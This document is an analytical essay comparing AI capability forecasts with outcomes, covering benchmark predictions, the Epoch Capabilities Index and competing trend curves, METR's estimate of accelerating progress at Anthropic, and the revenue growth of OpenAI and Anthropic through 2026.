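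In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used logistic curves in February 2025 to forecast benchmark scores for January 2026. They first fitted a straight line over time to frontier models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. These ratings use the Elo system and have no ceiling. They then fitted a logistic curve that converts a rating into a benchmark score. To forecast a score, they extended the line to the future date and used the curve to convert the resulting rating.

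Using ratings as an intermediate step makes more data available. Few frontier models had scores on any one benchmark, but nearly all had a rating, and data from weaker models could help fit the second curve.

To test the method, Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 older models by release date into four groups. They fitted the curves to the first group to predict scores for the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and so on. Across six benchmarks, the typical error for frontier models was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when they predicted scores directly from the date. Replacing the ratings with a combined benchmark score reduced the error slightly, to 8.2 points, but required results that many frontier models lacked. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, so the test is weak evidence of how accurate forecasts are eleven months ahead.

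The forecasts cover a simple scaffold and the best public scaffolds separately, because the choice of scaffold makes a large difference to scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple scaffold and 62% with the best one. The table compares the forecasts with the best scores at the end of 2025, as reported by Epoch AI.

| Benchmark | Forecast, simple scaffold | Forecast, best scaffolds | Best actual score |
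|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.73 | None | 1.13 |

Only the forecasts for the best scaffolds can be compared directly with the actual scores. The SWE-bench Verified forecast was 6 points too high, and the Cybench forecast was 16 points too low.

RE-Bench has seven open-ended problems and isn't scored in percent. A score of 0 matches the code the model starts with, and 1 matches human experts. Pimpale and colleagues put the ceiling at 1.67, the average of the highest scores that RE-Bench's developers thought achievable on each problem. Epoch AI puts the same average at 1.82. Pimpale and colleagues expected models to match the experts around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. A model had passed that level by the end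 of 2025, although its score of 1.13 covers only five of the seven problems.

The interval extends much further after the central date than before it. This is normal when forecasting a date, because halving the rate of progress adds more time than doubling it saves.

Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low, because almost all their data predated reasoning models. That may explain the results on Cybench and RE-Bench. But SWE-bench Verified also consists of automatically scored coding tasks, which should suit reasoning models, and the forecast for it was too high.

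### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast the state of AI at the end of the year. Most came through its newsletter and posts on X. According to Epoch AI's analysis, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years of it or less. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Ajeya Cotra, who later forecast a 24-hour record for METR's time horizon, came third.

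The last column of the table divides the actual gain by the gain the median respondent expected, using logits for the percentage scores.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome | Actual gain ÷ forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.5 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.9 |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
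| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |

Epoch AI considers most of these forecasts good and singles out Cybench as the exception. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified missed by seven percentage points and the one for OSWorld by 13, but the two misses are almost the same size in logits, which account for each point being harder to gain near the top of the scale. Progress on SWE-bench Verified was only half what the median respondent expected. AI 2027's prediction for the same benchmark had also been too high, as the AI Futures Project acknowledged.

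Respondents gave sensible reasons for both mistaken forecasts. Some expected SWE-bench Verified to rise quickly because AI companies optimize their models for it, and because scores had reached the steep part of the S-curve. On Cybench, many thought companies would be reluctant to report high scores that might suggest their models were dangerous.

The OSWorld scores from the start and end of the year come from somewhat different versions of the test. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of the tasks in July and later revised another 10% of the instructions. About a tenth of the tasks also use live data from the web.

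Respondents could also give an 80% interval for each forecast, and between 127 and 149 did so for each benchmark. The share of intervals that contained the outcome ranged from 70% for Cybench to 87% for SWE-bench Verified, so respondents judged their own uncertainty fairly well.

Respondents did worse on revenue. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of the 80% intervals contained the outcome. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was partly out of date, but a better one wouldn't have fixed the forecast. OpenAI and Anthropic together were at about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Many respondents extrapolated growth of two- to threefold a year, and even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

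Because scores can't exceed 100%, a forecast of SWE-bench Verified from a starting score of 72% could be at most about 28 points too low, even if it predicted no progress. Revenue has no maximum, so errors in revenue forecasts aren't limited in this way.

The remaining questions were about risk and public opinion. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' cybersecurity risk from low to medium, and a 65% chance of the same rise for autonomy. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, the median chance of a rise from medium to high was 30%. All three ratings rose. A fourth question, about persuasion, had a median of 40% but no outcome, because OpenAI dropped the category. Respondents also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The actual share rose from roughly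 0.4% to about 0.6%, and 73% of respondents' 80% intervals contained the outcome.

### MATH and MMLU

Forecasters in an earlier contest made much larger errors. In August 2021 the Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. The forecasters competed on the platform Hypermind for a $5,000 prize pool for each benchmark.

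On MATH, a set of mathematics contest problems, the best score was 6.9% when the forecasting contest began, and the forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%. Steinhardt (2022) reports in *AI forecasting one year in* that the outcome was 50.3%. On MMLU, the broad knowledge test, the forecast was 57.1% and the outcome was about 68%. Both results were in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions. The forecasters had expected MATH scores to pass 50% only in 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that surprisingly optimistic. Progress was somewhat faster than forecast on the video recognition benchmark and somewhat slower on a test of image classifiers' resistance to deliberately misleading images.

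The MATH forecast of 12.7% was too low, but it would have been too high if the question had closed one day earlier. A model called Minerva raised the record from about 7% to 50.3% on June 30, 2022, the day the question closed.

Some forecasters adjusted quickly. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) compares several sets of predictions for June 2023, when the MATH record reached 69.6%. Steinhardt made a personal forecast a few weeks after Minerva's release, and the outcomes fell at its 41st percentile for MATH and its 66th for MMLU. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH this time, but their MMLU forecasts were again far too low. At one point their median for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that combining two existing methods would already give 74.2%. In a separate tournament, generalist forecasters with strong track records initially saw only a 5% chance that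 MATH scores would pass 55% by 2024.

Both benchmarks have since become too easy to track progress. Voss (2026) reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance* that frontier models score above 88% on MMLU. GPT-4 reached 84.3% on MATH soon after the June 2023 deadline by writing and running code, which the contest's rules didn't allow. Newer mathematics benchmarks are far harder, but models now score highly on some of them too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, whose problems are harder than those in the AI Digest survey.

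### Why the errors run both ways

Flawed tasks lower a benchmark's ceiling, which slows the score's rise well before it gets there. At 80%, a score following a logistic curve rises only a little more than half as fast with a ceiling of 90% as with a ceiling of 100%.

This may have happened on SWE-bench Verified, where Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the tasks are flawed. Epoch AI doubts that flaws held the score down to 81%, because various models have together solved 87% of the tasks. That puts the ceiling above 81%, but flaws could still account for much of the forecast error. If 7% of the tasks are impossible, a model that solves 87% of the others scores 81%.

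Assuming a low ceiling as a precaution can also make a forecast wrong. Besides its 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitBench, according to OpenAI. A 90% cap on any of these benchmarks would have ruled out the actual score.

New training methods cause the opposite error, forecasts that are too low, and can then make later forecasts too high. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to about 25% within a month of the benchmark's release. Before o3, the median forecast in the AI Digest survey was about 30% below the eventual outcome. After o3, it was about 10% above, because respondents expected too much further progress. An Epoch AI analyst had thought even 75% a reasonable forecast. Part of the jump came from a difference in measurement. The 25% was from OpenAI's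 own test, while Epoch AI, whose figures the survey used for the outcome, measured at most 18.7% for o3.

The starting score affects whether a forecast is more likely to be too high or too low. A record score can't fall, so when the record on MATH was 7%, a forecast of 12.7% could be at most six points too high but as much as 87 points too low. Near the top of the scale, scores can't exceed a forecast by much, and flawed tasks matter most.

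The Remote Labor Index is now in the middle of the percentage scale, where a given error in logits changes the score most. The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was off by about half a logit after a year. An error of that size in either direction would put the index's automation rate between 55% and 77% in early March 2027.

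## The Epoch Capabilities Index and tests of rival trend lines

A single benchmark can track progress only until the best models get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers a longer period by combining many benchmarks, from old ones that only weak models fail to new ones that strong models mostly fail.

### One scale for models and benchmarks

The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They give each model *m* a capability C, and each benchmark *b* a difficulty D and a slope α, and assume that

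score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic S-curve. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope is high when a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, because a small gain in capability then raises the score a lot.

Ho and colleagues estimated all these numbers together from 1,324 scores covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Few models have scores on the same benchmarks, but overlaps connect them. If one model has scores on benchmarks 1 and 2 and another has scores on 2 and 3, their results on benchmark 2 put both models and all three benchmarks on the same scale. The fit doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't assume steady progress.

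Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty, or doubling them all and halving the slopes, leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Because the scale is arbitrary in this way, the index has no doubling time, only a rate in points per year. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense, at 0 and its slope at 1. On their scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The published index puts them at 130 and 150, so one original unit is about 24 points.

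The formula does, however, give a doubling time for the odds of success on each benchmark. The logarithm of those odds is α · (C − D), so they double at regular intervals if capability (C) rises by a constant amount each year. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of frontier models rose by 0.55 units a year. At that rate, the odds double every 15 months on a benchmark with a slope (α) of 1 and every five months on one with a slope of 3.

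A single capability score per model leaves out specialization. Claude Sonnet 4.5 does better on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified than its score predicts, while several Claude models do worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images.

### From units to time horizons

To make a gain of 0.55 units easier to interpret, Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with METR's time horizons. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that appear in both data sets and checked it on the rest:

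time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 · C − 4.58)

The fit has an R² of 0.85 and implies that a yearly gain of 0.55 units multiplies the horizon by e^(3.69 × 0.55), or 7.6, each year. The paper's main text gives the doubling time as around five months, but the calculation in its footnote gives about four. The 95% interval for the yearly gain, 0.45 to 0.67 units, corresponds to doubling times of 5.0 to 3.4 months.

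Starting from GPT-5's score and adding 0.55 units a year, the formula predicts a horizon of 41 hours on November 20, 2026, the day METR reported that the best models could do tasks of about a working week. The prediction was close because two errors partly cancelled. The index rose faster than 0.55 units a year, but horizons were shorter than the formula implies for the scores models reached. Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, of November 11, 2026 gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 169, which the formula converts to about 57 hours.

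### Eight curves on four measures

A straight line fits the index well over some periods, but other curves are also candidates. In April 2026 Epoch AI compared eight curves on four measures of capability: the index itself, extended back to March 2022; the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon on TH1.1; a combination of several mathematics benchmarks; and performance on WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems.

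| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | Constant for each group, with a possible jump between them |
| Broken line | One line, with a break if the data justify it | Changes once |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c · ln t) | Rises very gradually |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises steadily |
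| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises |
| Exponential | a + b · e^(ct) | Rises by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | a + b / (t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at date t₀ |

METR's horizons are expressed as logarithms here, so a single straight line means the horizon itself grows exponentially, and an exponential curve means it grows much faster than that.

Epoch AI used its out-of-sample test to compare the curves, refitting each one after every added observation. The first fits used data up to June 2024 for the index, January 2024 for METR, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch AI recorded the errors on the next model and over the following three, six, nine and 12 months. It had chosen in advance to use the six-month errors as the main comparison.

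Separate trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best on the index, METR's horizons and the mathematics measure. Reasoning models jumped ahead when they appeared and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. On WeirdML, a single line predicted best. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies haven't focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. Epoch AI suggests this may explain the steady pace, but it also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models appeared, which is too little to detect a break reliably.

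The evidence against a single line is stronger than the evidence for any particular alternative. Epoch AI tested its rankings by removing one observation, or a tenth of a daily series, at a time. A curve counted as one of the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. Several accelerating curves did well on each of the three measures, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate. Six months is too short to tell these curves apart, but over several years a hyperbola and a pair of straight lines would give very different forecasts.

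The number of tests is also smaller than it appears. The time between the first cutoff and publication held only three full six-month periods for the index, four for METR's horizons and two for WeirdML. Adding one model to the fit produces a new test, but it reuses most of the later data from the previous one.

### A break that was hard to foresee

The reasoning split had another advantage over a real forecast because Epoch AI knew in 2026 that reasoning models mattered and could separate them from other models. A forecaster in the summer of 2024 had no reasoning models to put on the second line.

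Epoch AI's scores from September 2026 show roughly what such a forecaster could have predicted. Five models set records between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. A line through their scores rises 2.3 points a year and reaches 131 by August 7, 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored 150.

The first reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out on September 12, 2024, but fitting a new trend line requires records from at least two dates. o1 set the next record in December. A line through o1-mini and o1 rises 23 points a year and predicts 157 for GPT-5's release date, which is seven points too high. A third reasoning model didn't set a record until the end of March 2025, so even a forecaster who recognized the break immediately couldn't have measured the scatter around the new trend for more than six months.

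Ho and colleagues ran a similar check and found a smaller error. They deliberately chose a cutoff close to a worst case, the start of September 2024, just before reasoning models arrived. Extending their frontier trend from that date would have slightly underestimated progress over the next year. Their data showed a faster pace before the break, about 8 points a year on the current scale, so the result depends heavily on the choice of earlier models.

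Dating a change in pace afterward is also difficult. One search for a break in the data put it in April 2024, with the pace rising from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Epoch AI later found a change in the same month, from about 8 to 15 points a year. That is five months before the first reasoning models. A fitted line whose two parts have to meet can't show a sudden jump, so it bends earlier instead. In Epoch AI's September 2026 fits, the reasoning line starts almost five points above the non-reasoning one, and the two lines would cross in February 2024.

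Ho and colleagues also tested their search on simulated data. When the pace of progress doubled and the noise was moderate, the search usually detected the change within two or three months. But when the pace hadn't changed, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% of the time in the worst conditions. They recommend using the search as a prompt for further investigation.

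### The index up to November 2026

Epoch AI refitted the two lines in September 2026. Record-setting reasoning models had gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. The latest of the 13 reasoning models in the fit was Claude Fable 5, released in June with a score of 162.5.

Claude Fable 5.2 followed on November 9 and scored 174, according to *The Epoch Brief*. The previous high was GPT-6 Astra's 169. The table starts from GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025 and extends each published rate to Fable 5.2's release date.

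| Basis of the rate | Points a year | Projected score | Too low by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning models, March 2023 to February 2025 | 6 | 158 | 16 |
| Ho and colleagues, all frontier models | 13 | 166 | 8 |
| Epoch AI, after the April 2024 break | 15 | 169 | 5 |
| Epoch AI, reasoning models to June 2026 | 14 | 168 | 6 |

Every rate was too low. The forecast in the last row used data up to June 2026, so it covered only five months. Epoch AI also published a 90% prediction interval for the next record-setting model, which runs from about 164.4 to 173.9 for November 9. Fable 5.2 scored at the upper edge of that interval. The trend line doesn't reach 174 until mid-April 2027, so the model arrived about five months ahead of the trend.

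Progress since June has been uneven. No model beat Fable 5 before September, although Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came within two points of it. The record then rose 11.5 points by November 9, an average of about 27 points a year over the five months since Fable 5. This could be the start of another break in the trend, or just a couple of unusually good models after a slow summer. The scores are also uncertain, with a 90% interval of 159 to 166 for Fable 5.

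### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Four days before that release, METR published evidence that Anthropic's progress had already sped up. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

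The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online explainer, describes the AECI as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Relatively few results link the internal benchmarks to Epoch AI's public data, so AECI scores aren't directly comparable with public ECI scores.

METR estimates that Anthropic's scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1, which is hardly a change, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

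Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough check that doesn't rely on Anthropic's data. The first period runs from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to autumn 2025, and the second from then to Fable 5.2. The rates below use only the first and last model in each period.

| Best models from | To autumn 2025 | To November 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12.9 points a year | 24.3 points a year | 1.9 |
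| Any company | 14.8 points a year | 21.8 points a year | 1.5 |

These ratios are close to METR's 1.9 and 1.4. In the public scores, Anthropic's ratio is higher than the ratio for all companies because Anthropic was catching up. Claude 3 Opus had set the record in February 2024, but by September 2025 Anthropic's best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, only matched what OpenAI's o3 had scored five and a half months earlier. In November 2026 Anthropic held the record again. The ratios are sensitive to the last model included. If the check stops at Fable 5 in June, they fall to 1.7 for Anthropic and 1.2 for all companies.

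METR attributes the speed-up mainly to AI now doing much of the research, and bases its guess of 80% on this. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. But METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025.

Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind this, saying it wanted to withhold confidential details that might speed up its competitors. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

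More than one trend line fits the published graph. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew it and found that a jump when Anthropic's Mythos models arrived, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also matched the data well. METR had argued against a jump alone, but a jump combined with a smaller change in slope is harder to rule out. On METR's trend line, Anthropic's scores are now rising 29 points a year, while dprkay's implies about 25. After a year, the two lines would be only four points apart, which is within the uncertainty of a typical score.

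This uncertainty matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for handling dangerous capabilities, ties a safety threshold to the pace of the company's progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it might reach this threshold imminently, and Cotra concludes from METR's report that it already has. But METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 extends both below and above the threshold of 2, and about a year of data can't narrow it much. Cotra also notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

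### Does acceleration depend on the scale?

All these comparisons assume that a point near 170 represents as much progress as a point near 130. Lewis argues that this equality comes from the formula and can't be inferred from the data. Under the logistic curve, a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark with a slope of 1 equals one unit of capability, and a rise from 50% to 88% equals two. Other S-shaped curves fit benchmark scores about as well and would space the models differently.

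Lewis considers that a minor problem, since another curve would barely change the overall picture. The larger problem is that people design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time. Many new benchmarks appeared in 2024, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, just as companies began training models for such work. Adding these tests may have tilted the index toward the strengths of reasoning models and so exaggerated their progress. As evidence, Lewis finds that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as high as those of older ones, but calls the case far from conclusive.

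METR's time horizons could contain a similar distortion. The shortest tasks need a single step, while longer ones need many steps to go right. If a model's success rate per step rises from 90% to 95%, its chance of completing ten steps in a row rises from 35% to 60%. Longer tasks therefore separate models more sharply. Lewis finds that progress on METR's tasks sped up at about the point where models had mastered the single-step tasks. The break in METR's data would then only weakly confirm the break in the index, because a change in the tests could have caused both. WeirdML, a single benchmark with a fairly low slope, showed no break.

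Epoch AI's scores can't settle this. Record-setting non-reasoning models scored between 126 and 138, and the reasoning models started at 137, so the two groups barely overlap. If each point above 137 represented half as much ability as each point below it, the reasoning models' gain of 14 points a year would be equivalent to 7 points on the lower part of the scale. That is close to the earlier pace of 6, so most of the acceleration would disappear.

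The initial jump is harder to explain away because it depends on the order of the models, not the distance between them. o1-mini outscored every earlier model in September 2024, and no non-reasoning model matched it until GPT-4.5, five and a half months later. Stretching or compressing the scale wouldn't change that order, though choosing different benchmarks could. Anthropic's return to first place from more than five months behind also depends on order. But METR's figure of 1.9 is a ratio of two slopes, so it has no fixed value unless the scale's units are equal.

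Lewis has another objection to treating time horizons as a measure of ability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. If ability rises in proportion to the horizon, the improvement between these two versions was larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, it was just over one doubling. Lewis suggests that the trend may be exponential because the time people need for a task is multiplied by a constant factor with each step up in difficulty. Steady improvement in a model would then appear as exponential growth in its horizon.

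### Forecasting a score or a task

A forecast that a model will reach 80% on a given benchmark by a given date, or that AI will complete a particular 40-hour task, doesn't depend on equal units, because anyone can check it by running the test. The September line was five months late for a score of 174, and relabeling the points wouldn't change that error.

The choice of scale still affects how a forecaster arrives at a date. A trend that is straight in index points is curved in percentages, so two people who extend straight lines on different scales will disagree. On the Remote Labor Index, for example, an exponential came closer to the November 2026 score than a logistic curve did. Such tests can show which scale is more useful for prediction without showing that its units are equal steps in ability.

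The best defense of Epoch AI's curve comparison is that it tested which line best predicted later scores, and the reasoning split did so whether the 2024 change came from the models, the benchmarks or both. But if new benchmarks caused part of the break, the fitted rate may fail when the mix of benchmarks changes again. Forecasts for a single fixed test avoid that problem, but they are useful only until models approach the test's maximum score.

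They also answer a narrower question than most people are asking. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. The two models in the title had the highest scores on the index, but none of the six met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee. Lewis suggests money may be the least bad measure of what AI can do.

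## Revenue growth at OpenAI and Anthropic

Customers decide whether an AI system is worth paying for, so revenue reflects kinds of usefulness that tests miss. In February 2026 Epoch AI fitted exponential curves to the annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic and calculated when Anthropic's revenue would overtake OpenAI's. By August OpenAI's revenue was close to its curve, while Anthropic's was about two-thirds above its own.

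### How the companies annualize revenue

To calculate annualized revenue, OpenAI multiplies its revenue from a recent four-week period by 13, according to The Information. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds 12 times its monthly subscription fees, as Ehsan (2026) explains in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, an article on the company's share-offering documents. Such a short base period keeps the figure current, but one unusual month can distort it. An AI consultant told Axios that a client had spent half a billion dollars in one month after failing to limit its employees' use of Claude. Willison (2026) points out that multiplying such a bill by 12 adds $6 billion to annualized revenue.

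When a company is growing fast, its annualized revenue is much higher than what it has earned over the past year. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $1 billion to about $9 billion during 2025, but its actual revenue for the year was nearly $4.6 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). The gap isn't a sign of exaggeration. If annualized revenue grows steadily by a factor *g* over a year and ends at *R*, the revenue for that year is

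R · (1 − 1/g) / ln g

With *R* at $9 billion and *g* at 9, this comes to $3.6 billion, which is less than Anthropic earned.

Until October 2026, most of the figures came from company announcements and press leaks. When Anthropic announced annualized revenue of $30 billion in April, the writer Ed Zitron was extremely skeptical. Anthropic's accounts have since supported its figures. Its second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion equals $46 billion a year, close to the $47 billion it had announced in May. Its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion equals $68 billion a year, which is between the $65 billion reported for the end of July and the $71 billion that Ehsan calculates for the end of September.

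Comparing the two companies is harder because they count cloud sales differently. When customers buy access to a model through a cloud platform, OpenAI counts only the share it receives from the platform, whereas Anthropic counts the full price. As You and Bye (2026) note in *An update on AI's most important number*, an Epoch AI newsletter, this inflates Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's. If Anthropic's revenue were overstated by a constant percentage, its growth rate would be unaffected, but it would appear to overtake OpenAI too early. For example, if OpenAI's method lowered Anthropic's revenue by 20% (an invented figure), the crossover would come about two and a half months later at the growth rates Epoch AI found. If cloud sales made up a rising share of Anthropic's revenue, its growth rate would be overstated too.

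### The February 2026 forecast

Epoch AI fitted growth trends to each company's revenue from the date it first reported $1 billion in annualized revenue. OpenAI's revenue grew 3.4-fold a year (90% interval 3.3 to 3.6), doubling every 6.8 months. Anthropic's grew tenfold a year (8 to 12), doubling every 3.6 months. The fits had R² values of 0.99 and 0.98, respectively. The fitted lines cross in August 2026 at about $43 billion, with a 90% interval for the date of February 2026 to April 2027.

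Epoch AI also found weak evidence that Anthropic's growth had already slowed. When it allowed a break in the trend, the best fit put the break in July 2025, with revenue growing sevenfold a year afterward. This moved the crossover to December 2026. The Bayesian information criterion moderately favored the model with the break, by a likelihood ratio of 7 to 1.

There were other reasons to expect slower growth. Epoch AI called extrapolation "an aggressive way to forecast revenues", because growth this fast often slows as companies get bigger. OpenAI reportedly budgeted for about 2.2-fold growth in 2026, and Anthropic projected fourfold at most. One reader of Epoch AI's newsletter thought threefold to fivefold growth much more likely and said Anthropic would be lucky to match OpenAI by the end of the year.

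The table compares these forecasts with the figures reported for around the end of July. It assumes that Epoch AI's lines cross in the middle of the forecast month and that the companies' own forecasts refer to annualized revenue.

| Forecast | Growth a year | Forecast for end of July 2026 | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Epoch AI's trend | 3.4-fold | $41 billion | Over $40 billion |
| OpenAI, own budget | 2.2-fold | $33 billion | Over $40 billion |
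| Anthropic, Epoch AI's trend | 10-fold | $39 billion | $65 billion |
| Anthropic, trend after July 2025 break | 7-fold | $31 billion | $65 billion |
| Anthropic, own projection | 4-fold or less | $20 billion or less | $65 billion |

Every forecast for Anthropic was too low, and AI Digest's respondents had similarly underestimated AI revenue in 2025. The forecasts that assumed the most slowing had the largest errors. Even 12-fold growth, the top of Epoch AI's interval, would have taken Anthropic only to about $43 billion, so uncertainty about the fitted growth rate doesn't explain why the forecasts were too low. Epoch AI had warned that its intervals covered only the statistical noise in the data.

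The slowdown that Epoch AI detected was probably real. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $4 billion in July 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*, and about $9 billion at the end of December. Revenue was therefore growing five- to sevenfold a year, depending on when in July the first figure applied. The trend break described the second half of 2025 well, but growth then sped up. A likelihood ratio of 7 to 1 is evidence that one curve fits the existing data better, but not that the latest growth rate will last.

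Even Anthropic underestimated its own short-term growth. The Next Web reported in June that the company had told investors to expect more than $50 billion by the end of July. The reported figure was 30% above $50 billion.

Anthropic seems to have overtaken OpenAI around the start of April, about four months earlier than Epoch AI's main forecast and with revenue of roughly $30 billion rather than the forecast $43 billion. At the end of February it was behind, with $19 billion to OpenAI's $25 billion. The two companies' combined revenue was about $55 billion at the end of March, according to You and Bye, and on April 6 Anthropic announced that it had passed $30 billion. The date falls within Epoch AI's wide interval. It is also consistent with a December 2025 remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called it "maybe even the most likely world" that Anthropic's revenue would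 pass OpenAI's within a year (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

The accounting difference makes the crossover date uncertain, but it probably doesn't explain Anthropic's later lead. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.7 times OpenAI's, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026). Counting cloud sales OpenAI's way would have to reduce Anthropic's revenue by about 40% to make the two equal.

### A doubling every 1.8 months

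In April 2026, someone who distrusted older data could have fitted a trend to that year's revenue alone. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of December to $30 billion on April 6, a 3.3-fold increase in 96 days. That is 1.74 doublings, or one every 55 days (about 1.8 months).

This curve was close at first, giving $49 billion for mid-May, the month in which Anthropic announced $47 billion. But it gave about $130 billion for the end of July, twice the reported figure, and about $400 billion for the end of October, five times the actual figure.

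In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026), Epoch AI calculated that tripling every quarter would mean roughly 80-fold growth a year, which it described as almost certainly unsustainable.

The doubling time was changing too fast to measure over any short window. The table shows the doubling time between successive reports of Anthropic's annualized revenue, assuming the May announcement refers to mid-May.

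| Period in 2026 | Annualized revenue | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| January 1 to February 12 | $9 billion to $14 billion | 2.2 months |
| February 12 to April 6 | $14 billion to $30 billion | 1.6 months |
| April 6 to mid-May | $30 billion to $47 billion | 2.0 months |
| Mid-May to end of July | $47 billion to $65 billion | 5.4 months |
| August and September | $65 billion to $71 billion | 16 months |
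| October | $71 billion to $81 billion | 5.4 months |

These figures are rough, since Anthropic often announced only that it had passed a round number. Its February and May announcements also came with news of funding rounds, and a company can choose to raise money when its growth looks best. But neither problem could explain the difference between doubling times of two months and 16 months.

### Slower growth since the summer

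Anthropic's actual revenue confirms the slowdown. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that quarterly revenue rose 144% between the first and second quarters and 47% between the second and third. Sustained for a year, those rates would multiply revenue by 36 and 4.6. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the weak third quarter mainly to strong rival models and several Claude models that users disliked. He also mentions claims that usage is usually low at that time of year.

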